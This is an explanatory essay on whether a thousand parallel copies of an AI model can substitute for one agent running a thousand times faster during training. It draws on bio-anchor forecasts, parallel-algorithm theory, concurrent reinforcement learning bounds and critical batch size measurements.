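# Parallel copies versus serial speed in AI training: can a thousand copies replace one agent that runs a thousand times faster?

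## The claim and the lifetime of experience it refers to

AI systems acquire most of their abilities from experience, such as processing text, playing games or learning to predict video. Suppose a system needs about as much experience as a person gathers by adulthood. Its developers could provide that experience quickly by running many copies at normal speed and pooling what they learn, or by running one copy far faster than real time. Forecasters who estimate the time and cost of training human-level AI have to decide how far copies can replace speed.

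The claim that a thousand copies can almost completely replace one agent that runs a thousand times faster comes from an exchange under *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 post by Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computer hardware. Cannell argued that the human brain operates close to the physical limits on how much computation a given amount of energy allows, and that this bears on when human-level AI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied that energy hardly matters. He imagined a machine called EfficientZero-9000, named after a real program that learned Atari video games from two hours of play. He wrote that nobody would care if the machine used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann did, if it were also smarter than von Neumann in every way and thought a thousand times faster.

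Cannell answered that, for training, such a machine would differ little from the thousand normal-speed agents in his own post. He argued that training divides easily among machines, so "1000x parallel is almost as good as 1000x serial speedup", and either way the system gets the equivalent of a human lifetime of experience in about a month. He added that only the copies are practical in the near term, because of how graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) handle memory. Kokotajlo did not contest the remark about copies. The two men continued to argue about energy, and neither tested the claim.

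The claim is a passing remark in a comment thread, so its exact wording matters less than its substance, which the forecast at the end of Cannell's post depends on. He wrote that if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a population of about a thousand brain-sized agents, on about as many GPUs, in a month or less.

### How a model learns, and what counts as a copy

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training starts with parameters that produce nonsense and improves them little by little. A program feeds the model a piece of experience, such as a passage of text with the next word withheld, compares the output with the actual next word, and computes a single number, the loss, that measures the mismatch.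 It then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Slightly lowering the parameters with positive rates and raising those with negative rates makes the loss a little smaller.

One such update of the parameters is a training step. Programs seldom update on a single example, because one example is a poor guide to the rest. They average the gradients from many examples, and the amount of experience that goes into one average is the batch size. Write θₜ for the parameters after t steps, B for the number of examples in the batch, ∇ℓᵢ for the gradient from example i, and η for a small number that sets the length of the move. Then:

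θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/B) · [∇ℓ₁(θₜ) + ∇ℓ₂(θₜ) + … + ∇ℓ_B(θₜ)]

All the gradients in the bracket use the same θₜ, so a thousand machines can compute a thousand of them at once without waiting for one another. The next step needs θₜ₊₁, which does not exist until the average is complete, so adding machines lets each step include more gradients but does not let the next step start early.

In the simplest arrangement, a thousand copies start with identical parameters, and each computes a gradient from its own stretch of experience. The training program averages the gradients and gives every copy the same updated parameters. "Copies" therefore means instances of one model that run at the same time and whose learning the developers pool. Without that pooling, each instance would learn only from its own few days of experience.

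Serial speed is the number of seconds of experience that one instance has per second of real time. A person's serial speed is one. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) points out that a model's serial speed is partly a choice, because researchers can often decide how many forward passes, or evaluations of its function, the model makes each second. Cotra expects 0.1 to 10 passes per second to be enough for work at a human pace. Average human reaction time is about 250 milliseconds, and fighter pilots' is closer to 100. At a serial speed of 1,000, a model that makes ten passes per second of experience must make 10,000 per real second, so each pass must finish in 0.1 milliseconds.

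Serial speed is the ratio of experience time to wall-clock time. Wall-clock time is the real time from the start of a training run to its end. Experience time, which Cotra calls subjective time, is the time that passes within the agent's own history. A brain simulation run at ten times normal speed would go through thirty years of experience time in three years of wall-clock time. Cotra also pictures a model that spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel while a few hours pass outside. One year of experience per wall-clock hour is a serial speed of nearly 9,000.

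The word "parallel" can be confusing here because chips can work in parallel either to speed up one agent or to run many. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, considers dividing a single simulated brain among some 400 chips, each responsible for a small cube of tissue. Together the chips increase the serial speed of one agent with one history. Cannell's claim is about what Byrnes calls "parallel experiences", in which several instances live through different things and share what they learn. Byrnes treats this as a separate possibility and does not assume that it will work.

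### The lifetime anchor

The choice of a human lifetime as the target comes from a style of forecasting that Cotra's report made well known. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold. Since nobody had trained such a system, she weighted six reference points from biology. One of them, the lifetime anchor, assumes that training takes about as much computation as one human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, an illustrated guide to the report, puts the end point at age 32, which is close to the billion seconds in the calculation, or about 31 years and eight months.

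The calculation has two factors. Joseph Carlsmith, in a separate report on the brain's computing power, had arrived at a median of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on ordinary computer numbers. Multiplying by a lifetime gives:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a small number by the standards of the field. In 2019, DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Cotra did not think human-level training would take so little compute, so she multiplied the figure by an inefficiency factor, a probability distribution centred on 1,000. She did this partly because many existing models already needed orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more data than a person meets in a lifetime. She also reasoned from how technology compares with nature. Human-made devices tend to need three to five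 orders of magnitude more energy to manufacture than their natural counterparts, and one to three orders more to run.

The factor moves the centre of the estimate to 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra then reduced the probability of very low values, which raises the median further, to about 10²⁸ according to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. She still gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. It was hard to reconcile with her estimates for neural networks, whose medians ran from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on how much experience a model needs before anyone can judge whether it did well. It also implied that a company could quite possibly have trained a transformative model already, for between $30 million and $1 billion, but none had done so even though several had the money.

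Byrnes rejects most of this, but he assumes, as Cotra did not, that human intelligence runs on a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks and that researchers will one day work it out. On that assumption, the absence of a cheap transformative model in 2020 proves little, because researchers had not yet found the algorithm. He also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted neurons and synapses into computer operations. Byrnes would put the factor well below one. He gives the example of a laptop, which multiplies two numbers in nanoseconds but would take vastly longer to do it by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor.

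The effect on Cannell's claim depends on whether the inefficiency lies in the computation behind each second of experience or in the amount of experience needed. In the first case, a lifetime is still thirty years long, and a larger computer can in principle keep training on schedule. In the second, the model needs 30,000 years of experience, which would take thirty years of wall-clock time with either a thousand copies or one agent at a thousand times human speed. Cannell's equivalence between copies and speed could still hold, but training could not finish in his month unless the developers ran a million copies.

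Systems from 2020 and earlier give some reason to worry about the second case. By Cotra's count, GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 subjective years of reading, or a hundred lifetimes. OpenAI Five trained on 7,000 years of the video game Dota. AlphaStar took 400,000 years, or more than 13,000 lifetimes, to master one game that human professionals learn in a few years. Cannell concedes that GPT-type language models would need three to four orders of magnitude more words than a person to reach human performance. He is more hopeful about the board game Go. He credits AlphaZero with reaching champion level after 4 million positions, or 40,000 games, about what a professional plays in ten years. But he breaks that figure down into 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which comes to 400 million. At his ratio of a hundred positions to a game, that is 4 million games, a hundred times the professional's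 total, unless training reused the same positions many times. So the month holds only for a learner that needs about as little experience as a person. Cannell sets much the same condition by making the claim depend on the brain's remaining secrets.

When Cotra released the report, she wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its quantitative estimates were "very much in flux", and in 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, traces most of her error to her assumption that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more productive each year. The later estimate was 200%. These corrections don't address the choice between copies and speed, and the anchor can't settle it either, because multiplying operations per second by seconds gives the same total whether one agent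 runs for all the seconds or a thousand agents share them.

### How much experience a lifetime is

Here, lifetime-equivalent experience means about thirty years, or one billion seconds, of experience summed over all copies. This conventional figure includes sleep, which takes up about a third of it. Byrnes suspects that the figure is far too high, because the smartest fifteen-year-olds program better than most adults and have not spent all of their fifteen years learning efficiently.

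Cannell uses a longer life of about 10 billion time steps of 200 milliseconds each, which makes 2 billion seconds, or 63 years. A step is roughly one glance of the eyes, one word or one percept. Elsewhere in the same post, he estimates how many images a person sees by assuming one per second for 32 years. He takes a single glance to contain about a million pixels, which compress to a tenth of a bit each, so a lifetime of glances comes to 10¹⁵ bits. He estimates that a brain's synapses can store about the same amount.

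Words are the natural unit for a language model. Cannell gets 10 billion words by assuming five per second, day and night, for 64 years. Cotra gives 2.5 words per second for conversation and 4 for reading, so a billion seconds of unbroken conversation would be 2.5 billion words, and the same time spent reading would be 4 billion. Nobody talks or reads around the clock, so the true number for a thirty-year-old must be a good deal lower. For comparison, GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

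A lifetime of experience means fifteen years for Byrnes and sixty-four for Cannell, a difference of about a factor of four. That is a lot for a unit, but it is small compared with a factor of a thousand, and it affects copies and fast agents alike.

### Checking the month

Together, a thousand copies would accumulate thirty years of experience in eleven days and 83 years in a month. Cannell's "month ish" is about right by his own definition of a lifetime, which is 10 billion steps of 200 milliseconds. A thousand copies would complete those steps in 23 days.

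| Arrangement | Wall-clock time | Total experience | Longest single history |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at human speed | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 11 days | 30 years | 11 days |
| One agent at 1,000 times human speed | 11 days | 30 years | 30 years |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 1 month | 83 years | 1 month |
| One agent at 1,000 times human speed | 1 month | 83 years | 83 years |

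The thousand copies and the fast agent have the same figures in the first two columns but different figures in the last. After eleven days, the fast agent has thirty years of experience, so something it did in year ten can have consequences in year twenty-five. Each copy has a history of only eleven days. Its parameters have been shaped by the experience of all thousand copies, so it may know much more than it could have learned in eleven days alone. But averaging gradients across copies does not lengthen any one copy's history, so no copy has seen how a plan turns out after a year.

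Large totals of experience are common in AI training. AlphaStar trained for 14 days, by Byrnes's account, and accumulated millions of seconds of play for every second of real time. This was possible because StarCraft games are short and many can run at once. It is much less clear whether such a total measures what a human lifetime provides.

### The argument in four premises

Kokotajlo's example, EfficientZero-9000, is a trained mind whose speed would let it complete a long chain of thought a thousand times sooner than a person. Cannell's answer is about how such a mind is trained, which is the subject here. A thousand copies might well train a model in eleven days, and a thousand instances of the trained model might then together answer a thousand letters in the time a person takes to answer one. But they would not necessarily finish a single difficult proof any sooner. Whether many trained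 workers can replace one faster worker depends on how the work divides, and the answer doesn't determine whether copies can replace speed in training.

For training, Cannell's conclusion needs four premises, most of which he leaves unspoken:

1. Experience adds up across copies. A thousand histories of eleven days must teach a model about as much as one history of thirty years. This fails to the extent that some lessons make sense only after others, or that the copies keep learning the same thing.

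2. Larger and fewer training steps lose little. A billion seconds contain 5 billion time steps of 200 milliseconds. One fast agent could update its parameters after every one of them. A thousand copies that update together after each time step make only 5 million updates, each on a batch a thousand times as large. The 5 million must accomplish nearly what the 5 billion would.

3. Developers can merge what the copies learn. If the copies average their gradients at every step this is simple in principle, but a thousand machines must then exchange results several times a second. If they learn separately for longer stretches, the exchange is rarer and their parameters drift apart, and someone has to find a way of combining them.

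4. Hardware can run a thousand copies of a brain-sized model, but cannot run one such model at a thousand times human speed.

The first three premises support the claim that copies are equivalent to the fast agent, and the fourth gives that claim practical importance. If the fourth were false, developers could build the fast agent and would not need to ask whether copies are as good. If the fourth is true but one of the others fails badly, the situation is worse than Cannell supposes, because hardware would limit developers to copies, which would not work well.

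The claim includes the word "almost" because, for learning, a faster agent can always do what copies do, while copies have no equivalent way to reproduce one long life. A single agent at a thousand times human speed could take turns at a thousand separate lives, one time step in each, save up the gradients, and update once per round. Given enough memory to keep track of all the lives, it would reproduce the copies' training run exactly and in the same wall-clock time. Byrnes similarly points out that a fast processor can imitate many slow ones working in parallel, but the reverse is impossible. The only open question is how far copies fall short.

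A moderate shortfall would hardly matter. If a thousand copies were worth a 500-fold speedup, thirty years of experience would take 22 days instead of 11. If they were worth a hundredfold speedup, it would take 110 days, which is still normal for an industrial project. But if they were worth only a tenfold speedup, one training run would take three years, and a run that went wrong near the end could add three more. Byrnes guesses that one or two full-length runs might be enough, after many smaller experiments, and that developers could often salvage a partly trained model. Even on that guess, training would take less than a year with a hundredfold speedup but up to six years with a tenfold one.

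## Work and depth: the part of a computation that copies cannot shorten

The more operations in training have to wait for earlier results, the further copies fall short of a fast agent. Computer scientists describe this with a computation's work and depth. The work W is the total number of operations, and the depth D is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, call W/D the parallelism of an algorithm. It is roughly the number of processors the algorithm can keep busy.

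### How long a computation takes on many processors

Suppose that every operation takes one tick of a clock and that p processors can exchange results instantly. They need at least W/p ticks, because each processor does one operation per tick. They also need at least D ticks, because the longest chain takes that long whatever happens elsewhere. Richard Brent showed in 1974 that a sensible schedule does not do much worse than this:

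time on p processors ≤ W/p + D

The proof sorts the operations into levels. Level one holds the operations that need no earlier result, level two holds those that need results only from level one, and so on through D levels. A level with w operations takes w/p ticks, rounded up, which is less than w/p + 1. Adding up the D levels gives at most W/p + D ticks.

Blelloch, Dhulipala and Sun (2023), in *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms*, bracket the running time between the lower and upper limits. A thousand processors speed up an algorithm at least 500-fold if its parallelism is 1,000, and at least 900-fold if its parallelism is 9,000. If its parallelism is only 100, the speedup cannot exceed 100-fold, and at least nine tenths of the processors' time goes to waste.

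Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, covers a simpler case. One part of the program keeps a single processor busy while the others wait, and the rest divides perfectly. If the serial part is a fraction s of the work, then:

speedup on p processors = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

If a job takes one machine thirty years and 1% of it is serial, the serial part takes 110 days no matter how many machines are added. A thousand machines reduce the other 99% to 11 days, so the whole job takes about 120 days, a 91-fold speedup.

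| Serial share of the work | Speedup on 1,000 machines | Time for a thirty-year job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 11 days |
| 0.1% | 500 | 22 days |
| 1% | 91 | 4 months |
| 10% | 10 | 3 years |

One machine a thousand times as fast would finish in eleven days in every row, because it speeds up the serial part too. A thousand machines give at least a hundredfold speedup only if the serial share is below about 0.9%.

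Work and depth are properties of an algorithm, and one task may have many algorithms, so we can't settle the question by finding a single serial share for AI training and looking it up in this table. A thousand copies that update together make only a thousandth as many updates as one agent that updates after every time step of the same experience. The copies are running a different algorithm, with about a thousandth of the depth, and we can't use Brent's bound or Amdahl's law to determine whether the model learns as much from it.

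### Taking turns, and two extreme cases

A fast agent can reproduce what copies do by doing each copy's work in turn, but copies can't always match a fast agent. A processor that runs p times as fast as the others finishes a computation with work W and depth D in W/p of their ticks. Together, p of the slower processors need at least the larger of W/p and D ticks, so they can match the fast one only if D is no larger than W/p. If D is larger, they take longer because each step in the longest chain has to wait for the one before it.

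Averaging independent measurements suits copies about as well as any task can. A single machine that averages a billion numbers adds them one after another. A thousand machines can each add up a million and then combine their totals in pairs, a method Blelloch and Maggs use as their first example of a parallel algorithm. A thousand totals become 500, then 250, and after ten rounds one remains. The job takes about 1,000,010 ticks instead of a billion, so the speedup falls short of a thousand by about one part in 100,000. The precision of the average depends only on the number of independent measurements, so it doesn't matter who collected them. The serial share also shrinks as the job grows, since combining a million totals takes only twenty rounds.

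At the other extreme, a program applies a function to a number, then applies the same function to the result, and so on a billion times. Each application depends on the output of the previous one, so work and depth are both a billion and the parallelism is one. A thousand machines finish no sooner than one, unless the function has a shortcut. For example, if the function adds three, the program can multiply three by a billion and add the result to the starting number.

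Both kinds of function occur in AI models. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward, with the newer state-space models, which also carry a memory. In a recurrent network the memory changes nonlinearly, so the network must process the third token before the fourth. In the state-space models the paper discusses, the memory changes linearly, by repeated multiplication with a matrix, so hardware can skip ahead by using powers of that matrix. This shortcut limits what the models can compute. A recurrent network can track a long series of shuffles of five objects in one reading, but the main kinds of state-space model proposed so far cannot do this if they have a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width.

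Within a training step, copies can share the work of averaging gradients, but the steps themselves must run in order. Copies shorten that sequence only if better averages let the program reach the same result in fewer steps.

### Problems that resist parallel solution

One task can have both deep and shallow algorithms, but complexity theory can help identify some of the tasks that have no shallow one. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. The class NC, which lies inside P, contains the problems that a parallel machine can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of n, using a number of processors that is polynomial in n. Adding up numbers is in NC, as the ten rounds needed to combine a thousand totals suggest.

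A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and every other problem in P can be translated into it quickly in parallel. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates given its inputs. Evaluating the gates in order is easy, but nobody knows a fast parallel method that works for every circuit. A fast parallel method for any one P-complete problem would, through these translations, give one for every problem in P. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists and that P is larger than NC, but nobody has proved it. Showing that a problem is P-complete is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that it has no fast parallel solution.

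A P-complete problem can also run almost a thousand times faster on a thousand processors. Rule 110 is a row of black and white cells in which eight simple rules give each cell's next colour from its own colour and its neighbours'. Predicting a cell far in the future is P-complete. Finding one cell's colour after a million rows takes about a trillion cell updates, with a depth of a million, so the parallelism is about a million. By Brent's bound, a thousand processors sharing the cells would finish almost a thousand times sooner than one. For problems of this kind, the theory does rule out cutting a million steps to a few hundred by adding ever more processors.

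The processors in this example all work on one row, much as Byrnes's 400 chips work on one simulated brain. Running a thousand separate rows, each on its own processor, would not produce the millionth line of any row sooner. Copies with separate histories are like these separate rows, and having more of them helps each one only if what one copy learns is useful to the rest.

### How often learners need to compare results

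The theorems about P-complete problems assume that the rules and inputs are known from the start and only the calculation remains. A learner also has to gather information. Many learners can gather it faster than one, but what each should try next may depend on what the others have just found. Several theorems measure this dependence by counting rounds of communication.

*Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) studies k players trying to find the best of the same set of slot machines, or "arms". Each arm pays out at random, with a fixed average that the players don't know. A careful player quickly drops the clearly bad arms and spends most pulls on the close contenders. If the players shared every result immediately, they could follow this strategy together, and each would need about 1/k as many pulls. If they never communicated, each would need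 as many pulls as a single player. Voting at the end would not reduce that number, because the vote is reliable only if each player has already made enough pulls to find the best arm alone.

With a single exchange at the end, the best possible speedup for k players is about √k, or 32 for a thousand players. The method that achieves this gives each player a random subset containing 6/√k of the arms, which is 19% when k is 1,000. Each player spends half the pulls finding the best arm in the subset and the other half measuring that arm more precisely, then reports the arm and its average payout. The group discards arms that few players reported and picks the remaining arm with the highest pooled average. The basic version succeeds with probability at least two thirds, and repeating it raises that probability. It requires √k to be at least 6 and no larger than the number of arms. Hillel and colleagues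 also proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, no method with one exchange can do substantially better in general.

A few more exchanges recover most of the loss. If the players accept any arm within ε of the best, they get a speedup of about k with a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε). In each round they share out the surviving arms, pool the results and drop the arms that are too far behind the best. With a fixed number of rounds R, the speedup is about ε^(2/R) · k. For a thousand players and an ε of 0.01, the speedup is 100 with four rounds, about 400 with ten and about 630 with twenty, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

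The players with one exchange lose time because they cannot jointly focus their pulls on the arms that might still be best. Focusing helps little when all the arms are about equally hard to tell apart. In that worst case, splitting the pulls evenly over all arms and pooling the results at the end is close to optimal, so the players lose little time by having only one exchange.

If AI training followed the same law, a thousand copies that learned alone and pooled their results only at the end would need about eleven months for thirty years of learning. If they pooled results even twenty times, they would need much closer to eleven days. But pulling an arm does not affect what happens next, whereas a copy that lives through a stretch of experience changes its own situation with every action.

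Guo and Brunskill (2015), in *Concurrent PAC RL*, analysed learners whose actions do have consequences. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). It has S states and A actions, and each action brings a reward and moves the learner to a new state with fixed probabilities. K copies of this world run in step, each in its own state, and a single program chooses all the actions and sees all the results. A discount factor γ below one makes later rewards count for less. Guo and Brunskill counted mistakes, meaning actions whose long-run value falls more than ε short of the best. With high probability, and without logarithmic factors, the total over all K copies is at most about:

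[1 / (ε(1 − γ)²)] · [S²A / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴) + SA(K − 1)]

When K = 1, the second term is zero and the bound is that of a single learner. The second term is therefore what using copies adds to the bound. It exists because copies explore redundantly. If a thousand of them start in the same state and one of the available actions is bad, many may try it at once, before any of them sees a result. A single fast learner would have tried it a few times and then stopped.

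This overhead is often tiny. If M stands for S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), the improvement over copies that share nothing is about MK/(M + K), which is close to K when K is much smaller than M and levels off at M when K is much larger. In a world of nine states with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, M is 9 million. A thousand copies then raise the single-learner bound on mistakes by about one part in 9,000, so the speedup is practically a thousand.

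This compares two upper limits, however, and the actual numbers of mistakes could behave differently. Guo and Brunskill checked with a nine-square grid world, averaging 100 runs of 10,000 time steps. The total number of mistakes rose only slightly between one copy and ten, but they did not test a thousand. They also extended the analysis to copies in worlds of several unknown types. The gains were again close to linear, provided that the types differ by a minimum amount and that a learner can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes worlds in which some mistakes are irreversible.

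Guo and Brunskill gave no bound on regret, the total reward lost while learning. *Concurrent Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025) bounds it for a different algorithm, which groups similar states together. Here too, the agents use their pooled samples well, since regret depends optimally on the total number of samples. All these results describe worlds with a manageable list of states or groups of states, which a large neural network that learns from video or text does not have.

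### A worst-case limit on the number of steps

Neural-network training is closer to optimization, which means finding the lowest point of a function by probing it. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) distinguishes two possible uses of parallel machines. They clearly help to compute the gradient at one point, but it is a separate question whether they can also probe many points at once and so reduce the number of rounds that must run one after another.

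*Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) shows that, in the worst case, probing many points at once helps little in minimizing a convex function. Convex functions are bowl-shaped, with no misleading local dips, though the ones considered here may have sharp creases. Suppose the function has n variables and in each round an algorithm may probe any number of points polynomial in n. For every such algorithm, there is a function on which the error after r rounds is still about 1/(2√(r + 1)) in suitable units. An algorithm that probes one point per round does about as well. The result holds as long as r is small compared with the cube root of n, and a similar one holds for functions with a guaranteed minimum curvature. Balkanski and Singer credit Arkadi Nemirovski with a closely related 1994 theorem, which they had not known when they wrote the paper.

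The functions in the proof are designed to make an algorithm find the solution one block at a time. Each function is the maximum of r + 1 pieces, and each piece encodes one block of the solution. Until the algorithm finds the first block, the first piece is almost always the largest and so determines the function's value. Extra probes in the same round therefore reveal nothing about the later blocks.

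Real loss functions may contain some of this structure, but nobody designed them to defeat the algorithm. The theorem's full formula also subtracts a correction that grows with r. For a function with 175 billion variables, as many as GPT-3 has parameters, the bound drops to zero after about 400 rounds, and beyond that the theorem gives no limit. A thousand copies that update together through a lifetime of experience would take 5 million rounds. In addition, the theorem is about convex functions, and the losses of neural networks aren't convex.

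The algorithms in the theorem receive exact answers, whereas a training program estimates each gradient from a sample of experience, which adds noise. Averaging over a thousand times as much experience reduces the variance of that estimate by a factor of a thousand. While noise is the main obstacle, this averaging can reduce the number of training steps, up to a limit called the critical batch size. The worst-case theorem allows for a large gain of this kind but doesn't estimate its size, so researchers have to measure it.

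### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that progress on many important problems in machine learning, such as reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, requires longer chains of dependent steps and not just more parallel computation. They call this the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. They compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with a single hard one. Both may take the same total work, but a group of solvers can divide up only the easy puzzles, because each blank in the hard one depends on the others.

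Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC, which they call TC. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it has fixed depth and cannot solve such problems in general unless the network is impractically wide. It can compute to a greater depth by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, a method called chain of thought. In experiments that Liu and colleagues cite, on four sets of mathematics problems, models did better with one long chain of thought than with a majority vote over many short ones, for the same total number of tokens.

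These results are about solving problems with a trained model. They support Kokotajlo's point about the speed of a trained mind, but they don't show that training needs such speed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they explain that they looked for theorems about training, found none and failed to prove any themselves, though they expect that others will. In their example, a transformer with 96 layers can process a training passage of 32,768 tokens in 96 sequential steps, because the whole passage is available from the start, but it needs 3,145,728 steps to generate a passage of that length.

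The hypothesis assumes that P is larger than NC, which no one has proved. It also concerns the hardest cases of each problem. Liu and colleagues note that a parallel method may solve most cases that arise in practice, or come close enough to the right answer.

Liu and colleagues go further on reinforcement learning, concluding that parallel computation cannot substitute for serial computation. They argue informally that a program can judge a way of behaving only by playing an episode, an attempt at a task, through to its end, with each situation following from the one before. But a thousand copies also play their episodes step by step, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many episodes speeds up learning. Their argument therefore shows a limit on copies only when an episode lasts longer than the time each copy has.

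*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) endorses the hypothesis and applies it to training. Its models learn from long records of activity, such as a programmer repeatedly improving code and fixing bugs, and they have to process each record in order. To find the gradient, the training program then works back through the whole record one step at a time. Current hardware is badly suited to this, and developers can do little beyond removing overhead to keep wall-clock time from growing with the length of the record. More copies would let each training step use more records, but the step would still take as long as processing the longest one.

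## Critical batch size: how far more copies cut the number of training steps

The number of training steps that copies can save depends on how noisy the gradients are. A gradient computed from one photograph moves the model's parameters partly in a direction that helps with all photographs and partly in a direction that helps only with that one. Averaging the gradients from many photographs cancels the second part. Once little of it remains, averaging over more photographs hardly improves the step.

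### How much one step can achieve

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) works out where averaging stops helping. Let G be the true gradient, averaged over all the experience the model could draw on. The gradient from a single example is G plus an error that averages to zero. Let V be the variance of this error, summed over all the parameters. If the program averages the gradients from B independent examples, the variance of the average is V/B.

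The program then moves the parameters against this average, multiplied by a step size η. Two things determine what happens to the loss. The first is the slope. On average, the move lowers the loss by η|G|², where |G| is the length of the true gradient, and noise has no effect on this term because the errors are as likely to help as to harm. The second is the curvature. The loss bends upward like the side of a valley, so a step that goes too far starts to climb the opposite side. If the curvature is the same number h in every direction, this costs ½η²h times the squared length of the noisy gradient, which is |G|² + V/B on average. Therefore:

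expected fall in loss = η|G|² − ½η²h(|G|² + V/B)

Choosing the η that makes this as large as possible gives:

best step size = (1/h) / (1 + B_noise/B)

fall in loss = (|G|²/2h) / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = V/|G|²

A step with a perfect gradient would reduce the loss by |G|²/2h. B_noise is the gradient noise scale, the variance of a single example's gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If the typical error in one example's gradient is ten times as long as G, B_noise is 100. A step based on one example then achieves 1% of the perfect step's reduction, ten examples achieve 9%, a hundred achieve half, and ten thousand achieve 99%. Going from one example to ten makes the reduction about nine times as large, while going from ten thousand to a hundred thousand increases it by less than 1%.

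The best step size rises in proportion to the batch size. Developers who add copies without changing the step size therefore gain little, and a fair experiment requires tuning the step size separately for each batch size.

Real loss surfaces curve far more in some directions than in others. McCandlish and colleagues give a fuller formula that weights each direction by its curvature, but they mostly used the simple one because its value takes almost no extra computation to measure. A program that trains on many machines only has to compare the length of the gradient before and after averaging across them.

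### What a thousandfold larger batch buys

If the noise scale stayed constant, the number of steps S needed to reach a given performance would be inversely proportional to the progress per step. Write S_min for the number of steps needed with perfect gradients. Then S = S_min(1 + B_noise/B). The number of examples E is B times S, or S_min(B + B_noise), and its lowest possible value, with very small batches, is E_min = S_min · B_noise. It follows that S/S_min − 1 equals B_noise/B and that E/E_min − 1 equals B/B_noise. Multiplying the two gives:

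(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

The noise scale changes during training, so McCandlish and colleagues fitted this curve to the steps and examples that real training runs used. They defined the critical batch size as E_min/S_min. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

To apply this to Cannell's claim, let r be the critical batch size divided by the batch that one agent supplies. A thousand copies supply a batch a thousand times as large, so:

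reduction in steps = (1 + r) / (1 + r/1000)

Each step now costs a thousand times as much, so the total computation grows by 1,000 divided by this reduction.

| r | Steps fall by a factor of | Computation grows by a factor of | Time for a thirty-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 92 | 2 years 9 months |
| 100 | 92 | 11 | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 22 days |
| 100,000 | 990 | 1.01 | 11 days |

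The second column also gives the speedup that a thousand copies can replace, provided each step takes the copies as long as it takes one agent. In the first row, the copies together need 92 times as much experience as a single agent to learn the same amount. They can match a hundredfold speedup only if r is at least 110.

The formula is Amdahl's law again, with 1/(1 + r) as the serial share of the work, or about 1% when r is 100. This version is more useful because researchers can measure r.

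### Counting situations instead of moments

We overestimate r if we take one time step of 200 milliseconds as the fast agent's batch and compare it with a critical batch size counted in frames or words. The agent could update after every time step, but as McCandlish and colleagues note, the noise falls as V/B only if the examples are independent draws, and successive moments of one life are not independent.

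An agent that spends an hour cooking goes through 18,000 time steps, but in the formula they count as far fewer than 18,000 examples. Averaging their gradients removes the noise that differs from one time step to the next, but the result is still a gradient for cooking. Updating after every time step doesn't solve this, because the errors all point in the same direction. They add up over the hour and start to cancel only when the agent does something else.

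A thousand copies in different places provide variety at once, so r should count separate situations. In their Atari experiments, McCandlish and colleagues ran many copies of a game side by side, took five consecutive time steps from each, and enlarged the batch by adding games, much as a developer would add copies. They first advanced each game by a random number of steps, up to 500, so that the games were not all at the same point.

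The average critical batch size ranged from 400 to 8,000 frames, depending on the game. At five frames per copy of the game, that is 80 to 1,600 copies. If the formula holds, a thousand copies could replace one agent running 75 to 620 times faster. Counting every frame as independent would give 290 to 890 times faster.

Words seem to be less repetitive than video frames, at least over short stretches. McCandlish and colleagues trained a language model on passages of 20 tokens and reported batch sizes in tokens, because they had found that the total number of tokens mattered most, however they divided it into passages. This result may not extend to a copy that reads one book for a week, because the book's hundreds of thousands of words share an author and a subject.

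### The first systematic measurements

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on tasks ranging from recognizing handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. For most tasks, they trained at many batch sizes, searched for the best step size at each, and recorded how many steps and examples it took to reach a series of performance targets. The trade-off curve fitted the results well in most cases, and the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten.

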